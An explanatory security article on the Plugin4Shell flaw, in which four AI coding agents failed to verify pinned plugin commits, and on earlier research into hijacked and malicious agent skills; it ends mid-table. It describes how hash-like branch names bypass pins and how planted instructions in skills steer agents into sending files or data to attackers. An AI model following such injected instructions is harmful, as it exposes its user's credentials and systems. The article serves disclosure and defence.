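# The Plugin4Shell vulnerability in four AI coding agents

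## How coding agents install plugins and why plugins are pinned

Plugin4Shell is a security flaw that affected how four AI coding agents install plugins: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of the security company AIR disclosed it. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents asked for the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it, so whoever controlled the plugin's code store could substitute other code. AIR classes this as zero-click remote code execution, which means an attacker can run code of their choice on someone else's computer without the victim doing anything at the time of the attack.

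### What a plugin can reach

A coding agent is an AI program that reads and edits code and runs commands on a developer's computer. If a developer asks it to fix a failing test, it may open a dozen files, install a missing package, run the test suite and send the result to colleagues for review. It can do this because it has the developer's access. In a company, as AIR points out, that access can extend to sensitive data, internal systems and the production environments that serve customers. Developers' machines also tend to hold credentials for other machines. Cloud credentials are often stored in ordinary files or in environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to every program it starts.

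A plugin is an installable bundle that extends a coding agent. Anthropic lists many kinds of component that a Claude Code plugin can include, four of which matter most here. Skills are instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach the agent a task. Commands are prompts that the user calls by name. Hooks are shell commands that run automatically when an event occurs, such as the start of a session. The fourth component is settings for MCP servers, which are programs or online services that give the agent more tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI's *Plugins* describes a Codex plugin as a similar bundle of skills, MCP servers and connections to apps such as Gmail or Slack.

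Some of this is plain text and some is executable code, but a plugin needs no special permission for either. A program normally runs with the rights of the user who started it, and so does anything that program starts. The agent runs as the developer, so the plugin's scripts do too. Red Hat (2026), in guidance for maintainers of Claude Code plugins, notes that no component runs in a sandbox, a restricted area isolated from the rest of the machine. A hook set to run at the start of a session could read cloud credentials and send them elsewhere before the user had typed anything. Anthropic warns that plugins can execute arbitrary code with the user's privileges, and that it cannot verify that their contents work as intended.

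OpenAI states that a user's approval settings, which decide what Codex may do without asking, still apply after a plugin is installed. According to OpenAI's *Package your plugin*, hooks are limited to plugins that a user installs by hand in the desktop app, and OpenAI keeps plugins with hooks out of its public directory. Approval settings mainly restrain the model, though, and in Claude Code a plugin's scripts can run without involving the model. Red Hat also points out that a skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, when the user agreed only to the install and not to each of those steps.

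### The spread of plugins in 2026

Much of this machinery is new. By 30 March 2026, Codex had a plugin system that bundled skills and tool connections (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Plugin System*). By 24 April, it also had commands for registering remote catalogues of plugins (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Plugin Marketplace*). Both dates come from an independent blog, and OpenAI may have launched the features earlier.

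GitHub, AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a shared standard, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Google joined as a core maintainer the same day, and Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) wrote in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that the company was starting to build support into its own products. Neither announcement lists Anthropic among the companies involved.

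Before Agent Plugins 1.0, a developer who wanted to offer the same skill and MCP server in several agents had to package them separately for each one. The standard lets one package work in all of them. The formats had already begun to overlap; for example, OpenAI's desktop app also reads catalogue files in the Claude Code format. A plugin that one author keeps in one place can now reach users of several companies' agents. The standard does not cover how safely the plugin reaches them. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent technology, leaves decisions about what may be installed, trusted and run to publishers, to systems that trace where software came from, and to each agent's policy.

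### From a marketplace entry to files on disk

A marketplace is a catalogue that lists the available plugins and where an agent can fetch each one. GitHub compares it to an app store, and it looks like one to the user, but an app store usually holds the apps it offers, while a plugin marketplace often holds only the plugins' addresses. In Claude Code the catalogue is a structured text file, and Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* requires only a name and a source for each entry. The source may be a folder next to the catalogue or a repository that belongs to someone else.

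A repository stores a plugin's code and its history using the version-control program Git. Each time an author records a change, Git saves a snapshot of the whole project, called a commit, and computes a 40-character identifier from the commit's contents and history. This identifier is called a hash, or a SHA after the family of algorithms that produces it. If anyone changes even one character in a file and records the change, the new commit has a different hash.

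Git also has branches, which let people get the latest code without typing a 40-character hash. A branch is a name that points to a commit. When the author adds a commit to the branch called "main", the name moves to the new commit. A repository has one default branch, which people get if they don't ask for anything more specific. Tags are names too, and authors usually attach them to releases, such as "v2.0". Whoever controls the repository can decide what a branch or tag points to, but cannot choose what hash a given set of files will have.

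To install a plugin in Claude Code, a developer first registers a marketplace, unless the plugin is in Anthropic's official one, which Claude Code adds automatically at the first interactive session. The developer then picks a plugin and sees a details panel, which Anthropic advises reading before continuing because it can list the commands, skills, hooks and servers the plugin will add. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the panel may show only a note that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. The developer chooses whether the plugin should apply to every project on the machine or to one repository. Claude Code looks up the source in the marketplace entry, fetches the code from the plugin's repository and copies it into a cache in the developer's home directory, which stores each version of each plugin separately. It also installs eligible packages the plugin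 depends on. From then on, it normally loads the plugin from the cached copy. Codex keeps a similar cache, arranged by marketplace, plugin and version.

An automatic update works the same way but doesn't show the panel. After a session starts, Claude Code waits a random time of up to ten minutes before checking for updates. It refreshes its copy of the catalogue and works out the current version of each installed plugin. If that differs from the cached version, it downloads the new version and tells the user that the plugin has changed. The current session keeps using the old code unless the user reloads, and the next session uses the new code whether or not the user noticed the message.

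If a plugin's author declares a version number, existing users get an update only when that number changes. Otherwise, Claude Code uses the commit hash as the version, so any new commit at the source counts as an update.

Default settings determine whether plugin code can change on a machine without any action by its owner. Claude Code turns automatic updates on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and leaves them off for community and third-party ones. In Copilot's command-line version, a user or administrator must opt in to automatic updates for a marketplace; otherwise, the program flags a newer version and offers to download it. Codex has synchronised certain plugins at startup since version 0.117.0, according to Vaughan's *Codex Plugin Discovery* (2026). OpenAI notes that refreshing a marketplace can also replace a plugin's files, even if the user has switched the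 plugin off.

### What a pin promises

Suppose a company's security team reviews a plugin, finds nothing wrong and adds it to the company's marketplace. The entry gives only the address of the author's repository. A month later the author sells the project or loses the password to it, and whoever now controls it adds a hook that copies credentials. The marketplace still lists the plugin as approved, but nobody on the team has seen the new code. This is a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust and install. AIR's earlier work on hijacked skills dealt with similar cases.

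Commit pinning, which AIR calls SHA pinning, is the usual defence. The plugin's author publishes it in a repository. The marketplace's operators review one commit and record its hash in the marketplace entry. The agent, on the user's machine, reads the hash and installs only that commit from the author's repository. Later commits do not reach users until the operators review one and update the entry. If an entry contains both a branch and a hash, Claude Code uses the hash. On most Git hosts, the installation works even if the author has since deleted the branch, provided that the commit is still reachable in the repository.

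A pin gives every user exactly the code that the reviewers approved, including any malicious lines they missed. It also covers only the files in the commit. Red Hat observes that an online MCP server can change its answers without a new commit, so a plugin that relies on one can still change after it is pinned. Pinning also works only if the agent confirms, at the last step, that the files it obtained belong to the recorded commit, and AIR found that this check was missing. Claude Code has a similar check for plugins distributed as zip files. The marketplace can record a digest, a fingerprint of the whole file, and Claude Code compares each download with it and refuses to install the plugin if they don't match.

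Pinning is optional in at least three of the four agents. In Claude Code, a Git-based entry may include a hash, a branch or tag, both, or neither. If it includes neither, the agent uses the default branch. Anthropic's community marketplace is stricter and pins every third-party plugin it lists to a commit after automated validation and safety screening. OpenAI says that Git-based entries in a Codex marketplace "may use" a hash, and its own example follows the main branch. Copilot's command-line version accepts a hash but does not require one. Gemini CLI must support pins in some form, because AIR found a way to bypass its pinning, but this does not show whether Google requires them.

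Even when every plugin is pinned, the marketplace catalogue that lists the pins can usually still change. In Claude Code, a user can tie the catalogue to a branch or tag, but not to a commit. The people who run a marketplace need a way to send out new pins. But anyone who can edit the catalogue can also replace the hashes in it, so the pins protect users from a plugin's author but not from the marketplace.

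Anthropic documents a hash field for every Git-based plugin source, and its own community marketplace fills in that field for every plugin. Red Hat's article of 18 August 2026 is therefore mistaken about what Claude Code can do when it states that plugin updates have "no version pinning, no content hash" and that a user who reinstalls gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment. The description is mostly right for marketplaces that leave the field empty. The version number helps little in that case. It keeps existing users on their cached copy, but it is a label that the author types in, and a new user who installs "1.0.0" receives whatever code carries that label today.

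Red Hat suggested that maintainers publish releases under tags and point users to those, which is better than following the default branch. It also recommends protecting the tags so that an intruder cannot move them. But this protection is a setting on the plugin's repository, so it does little once an attacker controls the repository. Pinning to a commit hash is supposed to cover that situation.

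## Earlier research on hijacked skills and plugins

A pin stops changes made to a plugin after the review, but not code that was already malicious when the reviewers approved it. By the time AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, researchers had demonstrated both kinds of attack, and criminals were using both. Most of the research dealt with skills, which people can also install without a plugin, but it applies to plugins too, since many of them contain skills.

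### Code that was malicious at review

PromptArmor's *Hijacking Claude Code via Injected Marketplace Plugins* describes an attack in which a user finds a plugin through a public registry, adds the marketplace it comes from and installs it. The registry in this example collects public marketplaces automatically, so an attacker's marketplace can appear there without approval. Once installed, the plugin bypassed Claude Code's human approval step and sent the user's files to the attacker. The theft relied on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

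Prompt Security, another security company, demonstrated a similar attack with a plugin from an unofficial Claude Code marketplace. The plugin was presented as a tool for managing a project's dependencies. Once the developer had installed it, any request involving httpx, a Python library for web requests, triggered its malicious behaviour. Each demonstration is a single example, so together they show that such attacks were possible but not how common they were. Pinning would not have stopped either attack, because both plugins were already malicious when installed.

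In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether agents notice malicious skills. They started with 471 real shell commands of the kind an attacker might use and had six language models turn each one into a harmless-looking skill. The resulting 2,826 test files cover 11 of the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods and aims. The researchers then tested two coding agents built for companies and completed 5,629 runs, 23 short of one run per file on each agent.

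The agents explicitly recognised a safety problem in 1.99% of the runs, or about 112. The attack did not necessarily work in the other 98%, because an agent can fail to carry out a command for ordinary reasons, such as a missing program, without noticing that the command was dangerous. The skills were also synthetic, and the researchers had disguised them, so agents might do better against clumsier ones. Still, a company that pins a malicious skill by mistake should not expect the agent to catch the error.

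Scanners, which check a skill for malicious content before anyone installs it, did little better in a test by the security firm Trail of Bits. According to the firm's *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), malicious skills got past the detector at ClawHub, a large skill marketplace, past Cisco's scanner, and past all three scanners built into the skills.sh directory. Of the four skills the firm made for the test, three took less than an hour to devise and build, and the fourth took a few hours. This matters for pins because a marketplace with thousands of entries is likely to rely on automated screening to review them.

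Estimates of how many malicious skills are in circulation vary widely. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, which serves users of the AI assistant OpenClaw, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), 335 of them used the same ruse, instructing users to first install other software that stole passwords and other data from Macs. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload a skill to ClawHub.

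The antivirus company ESET scanned a far larger collection of skills and found a far lower rate of malicious ones. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports more than 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000, or about 0.3%. That rate was down from about 1% in March. The number of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000 between March and May, partly because the number ESET had scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The 12% at ClawHub probably reflects one busy campaign on a marketplace that accepted almost anyone.

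### "The Story of Skills"

AIR's first study does not fit neatly under either code that is malicious at review or code that changes afterwards. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published it on 22 June 2026 as "The Story of Skills". Hoppe (2026) later retraced the experiment in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, using AIR's account and the records it left on GitHub.

The two researchers wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which promised to build a web page for the user's brand with Stitch, a Google design tool. They said the preparation took less than an hour. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, they targeted two signs that people take as proof of safety: GitHub stars, which users give to repositories they like, and a clean result from a scanner. They submitted the skill to a marketplace repository that already had around 36,000 stars and 156 skills.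 The marketplace accepted it, so the skill appeared in a repository that was already popular because of other people's work. They also promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner they tried marked it as safe.

The scanners had little to find because the skill sent the agent to an outside web page that AIR controlled, and AIR changed the page after the skill had passed its checks. Hoppe read the skill's file and saw no malicious code in it. The file was still available in the marketplace's repository when he wrote about it on 23 September.

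AIR says that it "seized control of over 26,000 agents" in this way, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that the skill only collected each user's email address. AIR's claim that a real attacker could have read files or reached internal systems is therefore an inference. The inference is reasonable because a skill can direct an agent that has all of its user's access, but approval settings or company controls might have stopped a more harmful payload on some of the machines.

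The figure of 26,000 agents is harder to assess. AIR does not define "agent" when it repeats the number in its Plugin4Shell disclosure. It may have counted the email addresses that came back, which would make the figure closer to a number of people. If it counted installations or runs instead, someone who used the skill on two computers could appear twice. The Next Web accepted the method but treated the number of agents, the presence of corporate accounts and the claim of full control as unconfirmed. AIR also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was launching its own marketplace at the time.

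A working pin would not have protected this skill's users, because it would have frozen the skill's file but not the outside page, which AIR could rewrite at any time. Pinning the versions of skills, as The Hacker News advised its readers to do, is still good practice in general. To catch this attack, a reviewer would have had to notice that the link led to a site that did not belong to Google, and then reject the skill or have the link removed.

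### "SkillJacking" and the 925 skills

AIR's second study, "SkillJacking", examined skills that other people had written and that users had already installed. AIR places it between "The Story of Skills" and the Plugin4Shell disclosure, so it dates from the summer of 2026. According to AIR's one-sentence summary, 925 skills "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" when someone took over the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents.

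That sentence does not identify the hijacker. Criminals may have taken over the repositories, AIR may have done so as a demonstration, or AIR may have counted repositories that anyone could have taken over. "Were hijacked" literally means that the takeovers happened, but AIR introduces the figure as something it "showed", just as it had shown the weakness in its first study by playing the attacker itself. It also names no criminal group and mentions no stolen data, which would be odd omissions if criminals had gained a route into 134,000 agents. The figure of 925 is therefore more likely to describe a demonstration or a count of exposed skills, though AIR's wording does not make clear which, and it would be wrong to cite the 925 as known criminal attacks.

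It is also unclear what "affecting" means. In the first study, AIR's own skill sent reports from the machines where it ran. The total of 134,000 agents, about 145 per skill, could come from similar reports only if AIR had put its own code into the hijacked skills. Otherwise it probably comes from public installation counts, and "affected" means that an agent had one of the skills installed, whether or not it ever received altered code.

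Pins are meant for this situation, whoever was responsible. An agent that checks its pin will install only the reviewed commit. If the new owner has deleted that commit, the installation will fail, which is a nuisance but doesn't put hostile code on the machine.

### Skills that turned malicious after release

Instead of taking over someone else's repository, an attacker can start one that looks honest and make it malicious later. Orca Security, a cloud security company, tested this approach in research that AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) summarised in May. Orca built three complete attacks on a skill marketplace, all using malicious skills that had passed the platform's audits, and confirmed that the code ran on users' systems. In one attack, the skill became harmful only after an update. Orca advised users to avoid blind updates and pin versions where possible, and asked marketplaces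 to let users inspect what an update changes.

Criminals had the same idea. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on a campaign, uncovered by the security company Zenity, in which attackers let their skills gather installations and then added malicious code. One family of skills reached 1.7 million installations, though one user can install a skill many times. Vercel and Microsoft's GitHub removed the skills and their repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, which also notes that Zenity sells protection against such attacks. People who had already installed the skills still had to delete them by hand.

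A pin to one of the early, harmless versions would have kept the later code from users. But the marketplace's operators would eventually have wanted to move the pin to a newer version, and they would then have had to spot the malicious code themselves.

A campaign that AIR documented after the Plugin4Shell disclosure shows roughly how the two kinds of attack can mix. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that the campaign, which AIR calls TrojanPony, had been running since July. The attackers copied well-known skills and plugins, added words such as "improved" to the names, and included software that steals passwords on Windows. On 26 November AIR counted 487 infected public repositories. Hundreds of them were copies that were malicious from the start, so pinning them would not have helped. Twenty belonged to a legitimate developer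 whose access token the attackers had stolen. Anyone who had pinned that developer's work before the theft would have been safe if their agent enforced the pin.

Those twenty repositories are only 4% of the total, but a careful user had the least chance of noticing anything wrong with them, because the author and the address were both genuine. Someone wary of a copy with "improved" in its name would have had no such clue. A pin works without clues, because the agent only has to compare two hashes and doesn't have to judge whether the code is dangerous.

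## The flaw found in May 2026

In May 2026, AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the commit named in the pin, then treated the installation as successful without checking which commit had arrived. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the researchers had working attacks against all four agents and told each vendor in June.

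AIR describes the omission as one design error that every vendor made. After an installer requests a commit by its hash, a further check is redundant only if Git treats the 40 characters as a hash and nothing goes wrong between the download and the files reaching the disk. The first condition failed in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, and the second failed in Gemini CLI. The error is easy to make because someone writing an installer could reasonably expect Git either to deliver the requested commit or to report an error.

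### One name, two readings

Git often accepts either a branch name or a commit hash in the same place and works out which one it was given. People rarely notice this because they give branches names like "main" or "fix-login", but Git also allows a branch name that looks exactly like a 40-character commit hash. When a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git silently uses the branch, according to The Next Web.

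A phone would have a similar problem if it searched its contact names before dialling. If someone had saved a contact under a name made up of digits, typing those digits would call that contact instead of the number.

In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the agent could therefore pass Git the hash from the marketplace entry and receive whatever a branch of the same name pointed to. The hash was meant to pin the plugin to code that the repository's owner could not change, but Git read it as the name of a branch, which the owner could point at any code.

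The attack substitutes code whose hash differs from the approved one, so it does not forge a hash. The approved commit can remain unaltered in the repository.

Gemini CLI failed at a later step. It fetched the right commit, but when writing the files to disk, it referred to the download by a name that Git could also interpret in two ways. The Next Web reports that the correct code never reached the disk. The name was not a hash, so rules against branch names that look like hashes do not prevent this variant.

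In late October, GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line version still described pinned installs to marketplace operators as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". A force-push overwrites a branch's history on the server. A pin protects against someone who rewrites or moves the branch that a plugin normally uses, but this protection fails if the agent wrongly interprets the pin as a branch name.

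### How a final comparison stops the installation

Suppose a company's marketplace lists a plugin that drafts release notes. The security team reviewed one commit and recorded its hash, shortened here to a3f9c1. An attacker who wants to steal credentials has since taken control of the plugin's repository and added a malicious commit, 7e20bd. When a developer installs the plugin, the agent requests a3f9c1 but receives 7e20bd.

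| | Without a final comparison | With a final comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Commit the marketplace approved | a3f9c1 | a3f9c1 |
| Commit the agent asked for | a3f9c1 | a3f9c1 |
| Commit that arrived | 7e20bd | 7e20bd |
| Entry in the log | Installed release-notes at a3f9c1 | Expected a3f9c1, found 7e20bd; installation stopped |
| Plugin code that can run | 7e20bd | None |

The hashes and log entries are invented, but The Next Web describes the same outcome, in which a vulnerable agent reports a clean install at the pinned commit. The log in the middle column is wrong because the agent copied the hash from its own request. If the security team later checked the log against the marketplace, it would find no mismatch, since both hashes came from the same marketplace entry. Reviewing the plugin again would not help either, because the team would open a3f9c1 and find the harmless code it had already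 approved. To discover the substitution, someone would have to examine the files on the developer's machine.

In the right-hand column, the agent compares the hash of the commit actually on disk with the pin. The two differ, so the agent stops before loading anything. This check works regardless of how the wrong commit got there. To pass it, an attacker would have to produce malicious code with the same hash as the approved commit, which is far harder than choosing a name.

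The check has to come after the last step that can change the files and before any of the plugin's code runs. If Gemini CLI had compared the hashes straight after the download, they would have matched, and the wrong files would still have ended up on disk. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, both variants lacked a final check of the active commit once the files were in place. One comparison at that point therefore deals with both, even though their causes differ.

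The Next Web calls this a one-line fix. OpenAI's public list of changes for the corrected version of Codex includes an item called "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", as the technology site Digital Matters noted in *A Pinned Coding-Agent Plugin Is Not Always Pinned* (2026). The item's name suggests that OpenAI added a comparison of this kind.

The marketplace cannot make the comparison for the agent, because the agent interprets the pin on the user's machine. AIR concludes that only a change to the agent can restore the guarantee.

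### What an attack needs

An attacker must control the plugin's repository. Digital Matters lists three ways this can happen: the plugin's author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. The attack works even if the marketplace is honest, and the attacker needs no earlier access to the victim's computer. AIR's work on hijacked skills concerned this first condition, control of the repository, though it is not yet clear what its 925 cases are.

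The victim must also be using a version of the agent that lacks the final check, and must install or update a pinned plugin from that repository. If a marketplace entry follows a branch instead, whoever controls the repository can change the plugin without Plugin4Shell by adding a commit to that branch. The flaw removed the extra protection that pinning was supposed to give, so the people it affected had followed the usual security advice. They were also less likely to suspect a change than someone who knew their plugin followed the latest code.

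The variant in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot also requires that the service hosting the repository allow branch names that look like hashes. In a passage quoted by Help Net Security, AIR says that GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and any self-hosted Git server allow them. Git permits these names by default, so a host has to add its own rule to forbid them. The quoted passage does not mention GitLab, another large code host.

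Whether the attack works depends on where the plugin's repository is hosted, which can differ from where the marketplace keeps its catalogue. For example, a catalogue on GitHub can list a plugin whose code is on Bitbucket. This also applies to Copilot, GitHub's own agent. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's command-line version can install plugins from any Git address, and marketplace entries for such addresses can include a pin. GitHub's ban on these names, which the company cited in its response to AIR, therefore protects Copilot users only when the plugin itself is on GitHub.

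The ban is an obstacle to attacks on those plugins. Someone who takes over a GitHub repository can't get around it just by copying the plugin to another host, because the marketplace entry would still contain the old address until the marketplace's operators changed it. If AIR is right about self-hosted servers, a company that keeps its plugins on its own server doesn't have this protection, but an attacker would first need access to a repository on that server, for example by stealing an employee's credentials.

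As a partial defence, marketplaces could follow GitHub's rule and refuse plugins from any host that allows ambiguous, hash-like names. AIR says that in practice this would mean accepting only plugins on GitHub and excluding other hosts that the agents officially support. It would also not protect Gemini CLI users, because an attacker who controls the repository can exploit a vulnerable agent despite the ban on these names.

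### How updates reach plugins already installed

A developer who installed the correct commit before an attacker took over the repository has a clean copy on disk, and changes to the repository do not affect that copy. The developer is at risk again when the agent next fetches the plugin.

A routine marketplace update can expose plugins that are already installed. When the marketplace's operators approve a new version and change the pin, agents that update automatically fetch the plugin again, using the same faulty step as in a first installation. If an attacker controls the repository by then, users may receive a different commit from the one the operators approved. In Help Net Security's report, AIR says it calls the flaw zero-click because the substitution can reach installed plugins this way "with no user action".

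An agent with a correct cached copy of the plugin normally doesn't need to fetch it again until the marketplace changes the pin. To reach those users, the attacker has to wait for that change or persuade the marketplace's operators to approve a new version. New users have no cached copy, so they are exposed as soon as they install the plugin.

AIR says that background updates are the default in Claude Code and Codex. For Claude Code, this claim is broader than the settings Anthropic documented in November 2026. Under those settings, the only marketplaces that update automatically by default are most official ones and those that users add from their claude.ai accounts. The community marketplace, where Anthropic pins every plugin, does not. Anthropic may have changed the defaults since AIR tested Claude Code, but under the November settings many users with pinned third-party plugins would have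 had to start an update themselves.

If automatic updates are on, a developer could open the agent and be running different code from the day before, without doing anything else.

The published evidence is weaker for Codex. OpenAI documents marketplace refreshes, and Vaughan reported synchronisation at startup. Both are consistent with AIR's account, but neither shows that every pinned plugin updates automatically by default.

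According to GitHub's documentation, users of Copilot's command-line version must generally opt in to automatic plugin updates. The exception is plugins from the built-in marketplace, awesome-copilot, which update automatically at the start of each session if the user has marked the working folder as trusted. A project's own settings cannot turn on automatic updates for other marketplaces, so someone cannot enable them on a colleague's machine by adding a line to a shared repository.

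Some Copilot users may have automatic updates, without having chosen them, for a second marketplace called copilot-plugins, which GitHub used to include by default. When GitHub stopped including it, the company moved people who had already installed plugins from there to a setting that keeps the updates on. GitHub turns automatic updates off by default in continuous integration, where servers build and test software without a person present. If a user accepts Copilot's offer to download a newer version, the update would presumably run the same unchecked step.

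Help Net Security does not state Gemini CLI's default setting for plugin updates, and AIR mentions background updates only for Claude Code and Codex. Gemini CLI users may therefore not have been exposed automatically in the same way, but they could still receive the wrong code when installing a plugin for the first time.

### Why the AI model plays no part

Most of the attacks on skills described earlier depended on a language model reading and following malicious instructions. Plugin4Shell works before that stage. The part that fails is the agent's installer, an ordinary program that reads an address and a hash from the catalogue, fetches the code with Git and saves it. The model does not choose which commit to install, and an attacker does not have to trick it. IlSoftware.it places the fault in the mechanism that should guarantee the integrity of downloaded code, and AIR calls Plugin4Shell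 an attack on the distribution layer underneath the agent.

Neither a more capable model nor one trained to resist prompt injection would have prevented the substitution, because the installer saves the files without any check by the model.

Once the plugin is installed, the model might refuse to follow harmful instructions in a substituted skill, but a malicious hook can run without involving the model.

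## How the four vendors responded, June to October 2026

AIR reported the flaw privately to all four vendors in June 2026 and published it on 17 September, 11 to 15 weeks later. Researchers commonly wait about 90 days before publishing so that vendors can fix a flaw before attackers learn how to exploit it, and AIR's timing fits that custom. By 17 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, Microsoft had not, and Google had said it never would.

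According to Digital Matters, Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June, Google gave its refusal on 4 August, and AIR verified OpenAI's fix on 12 August. Digital Matters' retelling of the timeline has no later entry for Microsoft.

### Anthropic's unannounced fix

Anthropic was the quickest, though its repair was small. The first fixed version of Claude Code, 2.1.179, was released on 16 June, according to GitHub. AIR contacted the vendors no earlier than 1 June, so the repair took Anthropic at most 15 days.

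The release notes for 2.1.179 do not mention checking a pin. Digital Matters read all nine items and found that they covered dropped connections, scrolling and, for plugins, only loading speed.

The claim that this version contains the fix therefore depends on AIR's account and on what Anthropic told AIR. Help Net Security, IlSoftware.it and The Next Web give the same version number, but they were reporting on AIR's disclosure, so their agreement adds little evidence. The timeline records a confirmation by Anthropic but no test by AIR. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt the number, because AIR could have tried its working attack on the new version, and a failed fix would have made its disclosure more newsworthy.

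Anthropic may have had a good reason not to announce in June that Claude Code now checked which commit it had received. The other three agents still had the same flaw, and the announcement would have shown attackers where to look. That reason no longer applied once AIR published the details on 17 September.

The silence probably did most users no harm. Claude Code can update itself separately from its plugins. In an advisory about an earlier flaw, reproduced in GitLab's database, Anthropic wrote that users on standard automatic updates would already have the fix, and advised those who update manually to upgrade. If 2.1.179 went out the same way, most users received the fix in June without knowing they needed it.

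People who update by hand were worse off. Some companies test new versions before installing them, and some build servers stay on one version for months. Nothing in the release notes for 2.1.179 gave their administrators a reason to hurry, and there was no public account of the flaw for three months. Claude Code is now well past 2.1.179, so anyone who has since upgraded for another reason should also have the fix.

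### The line in OpenAI's changelog

OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. AIR verified the fix on 12 August, between six and ten weeks after reporting the vulnerability, but OpenAI may have released it somewhat earlier.

The evidence for OpenAI's fix is better than the evidence for Claude Code. AIR checked the fix itself, and Digital Matters found it listed in OpenAI's public changelog as "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts".

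But the changelog item was a poor warning. Its five words did not include a severity or the affected versions, or mention that an attacker could run code on the user's machine, so a reader could take the change for routine tidying. After 17 September, anyone who had heard of Plugin4Shell could connect the item to it. Before then, the item was arguably more useful to attackers than to users, because an attacker could infer that earlier versions did not verify the commit and look for the same flaw in other agents. Anthropic avoided this risk by leaving its fix out of the notes. If OpenAI's item appeared with the release, OpenAI ran the risk for about five weeks or a little longer.

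### GitHub's answer in place of a patch

Copilot had no fix when AIR published. According to Help Net Security, AIR had told Microsoft, which owns GitHub, about the vulnerability. GitHub's explanation, as reported by IlSoftware.it, was that its platform prevents anyone from creating branches or tags that imitate commit hashes. AIR replied that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere.

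The two sides agree on the facts but disagree on whether a hosting service's rule can replace a check in the agent. When a plugin is hosted on another company's server, Copilot is the only part of the process GitHub can change.

GitHub's rule protects Claude Code and Codex users as well as it protects Copilot users, because all three agents had the same variant of the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI could have given the same answer as GitHub, but they changed their agents.

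Microsoft may consider the remaining risk too small to be urgent. That would be reasonable if nearly all Copilot plugins are on GitHub, which seems likely for public ones. It is less convincing for private plugins, because companies that run their own Git servers often do so to keep closer control of their code, and they are also more likely than most to review and pin plugins.

The evidence that Copilot remained unpatched is strongest for September. AIR reported no fix on 17 September, and The Next Web wrote four days later that Microsoft had shipped none. On 27 September, Digital Matters looked for a changelog entry about verifying the commit and did not find one. This is weaker evidence, because GitHub could have added the verification without announcing it. The same search would have missed Anthropic's fix.

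GitHub's documentation also does not establish whether Copilot is still vulnerable, because its late-October promise about pinned installs would be true if GitHub had quietly fixed Copilot. The safest description is that Copilot has no known fix, and the last direct evidence dates from September.

### Gemini CLI's retirement

Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch the flaw and that Gemini CLI was deprecated. Deprecated software usually still runs, but its maker advises against using it and plans to withdraw it. Google pointed users to its newer agent, Antigravity.

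Google probably decided to retire Gemini CLI before AIR told it about Plugin4Shell. According to Digital Matters, Google moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to Antigravity's command-line version in June, the same month in which AIR sent its reports. Such a move normally takes months of preparation, and few companies would make it to avoid a small repair. The Next Web gives the events in that order, saying that Google will not fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring it. Help Net Security wrote that Google had gone as far as "deprecating Gemini CLI altogether rather than patching it", which could give the impression that Google dropped the product because of Plugin4Shell.

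Digital Matters writes, however, that Google is retiring the program "for most users" and that the June move concerned consumers, which suggests that some business customers can still use Gemini CLI. It is unclear whether they still receive updates. If they do, Google's answer in August indicates that it would be maintaining a product for paying customers without fixing a known vulnerability. Their copies will also stay unpatched if updates have stopped.

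Gemini CLI users have less protection than Copilot users, because GitHub's rule does not stop the variant of the flaw that affects Gemini CLI. Help Net Security correctly concludes that every existing installation "stays exposed indefinitely", but the number of people at risk should shrink as users move to other agents. Those most likely to remain at risk are people with an old copy on a machine they rarely think about, and any businesses that Google still allows to use Gemini CLI.

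Help Net Security reports that Google built Antigravity without the plugin pinning system that the attack relies on. Antigravity is therefore immune to Plugin4Shell, but only in the sense that it has no pins to bypass. Moving to it removes a protection only for users who relied on pins to keep plugins at their reviewed versions. Unless Antigravity controls plugin changes in some other way, someone who takes over a plugin's repository might be able to reach its users through an ordinary update.

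### The four responses compared

| Agent | First fixed version | Date | Public notice from the vendor | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June | None in the release notes | Fixed |
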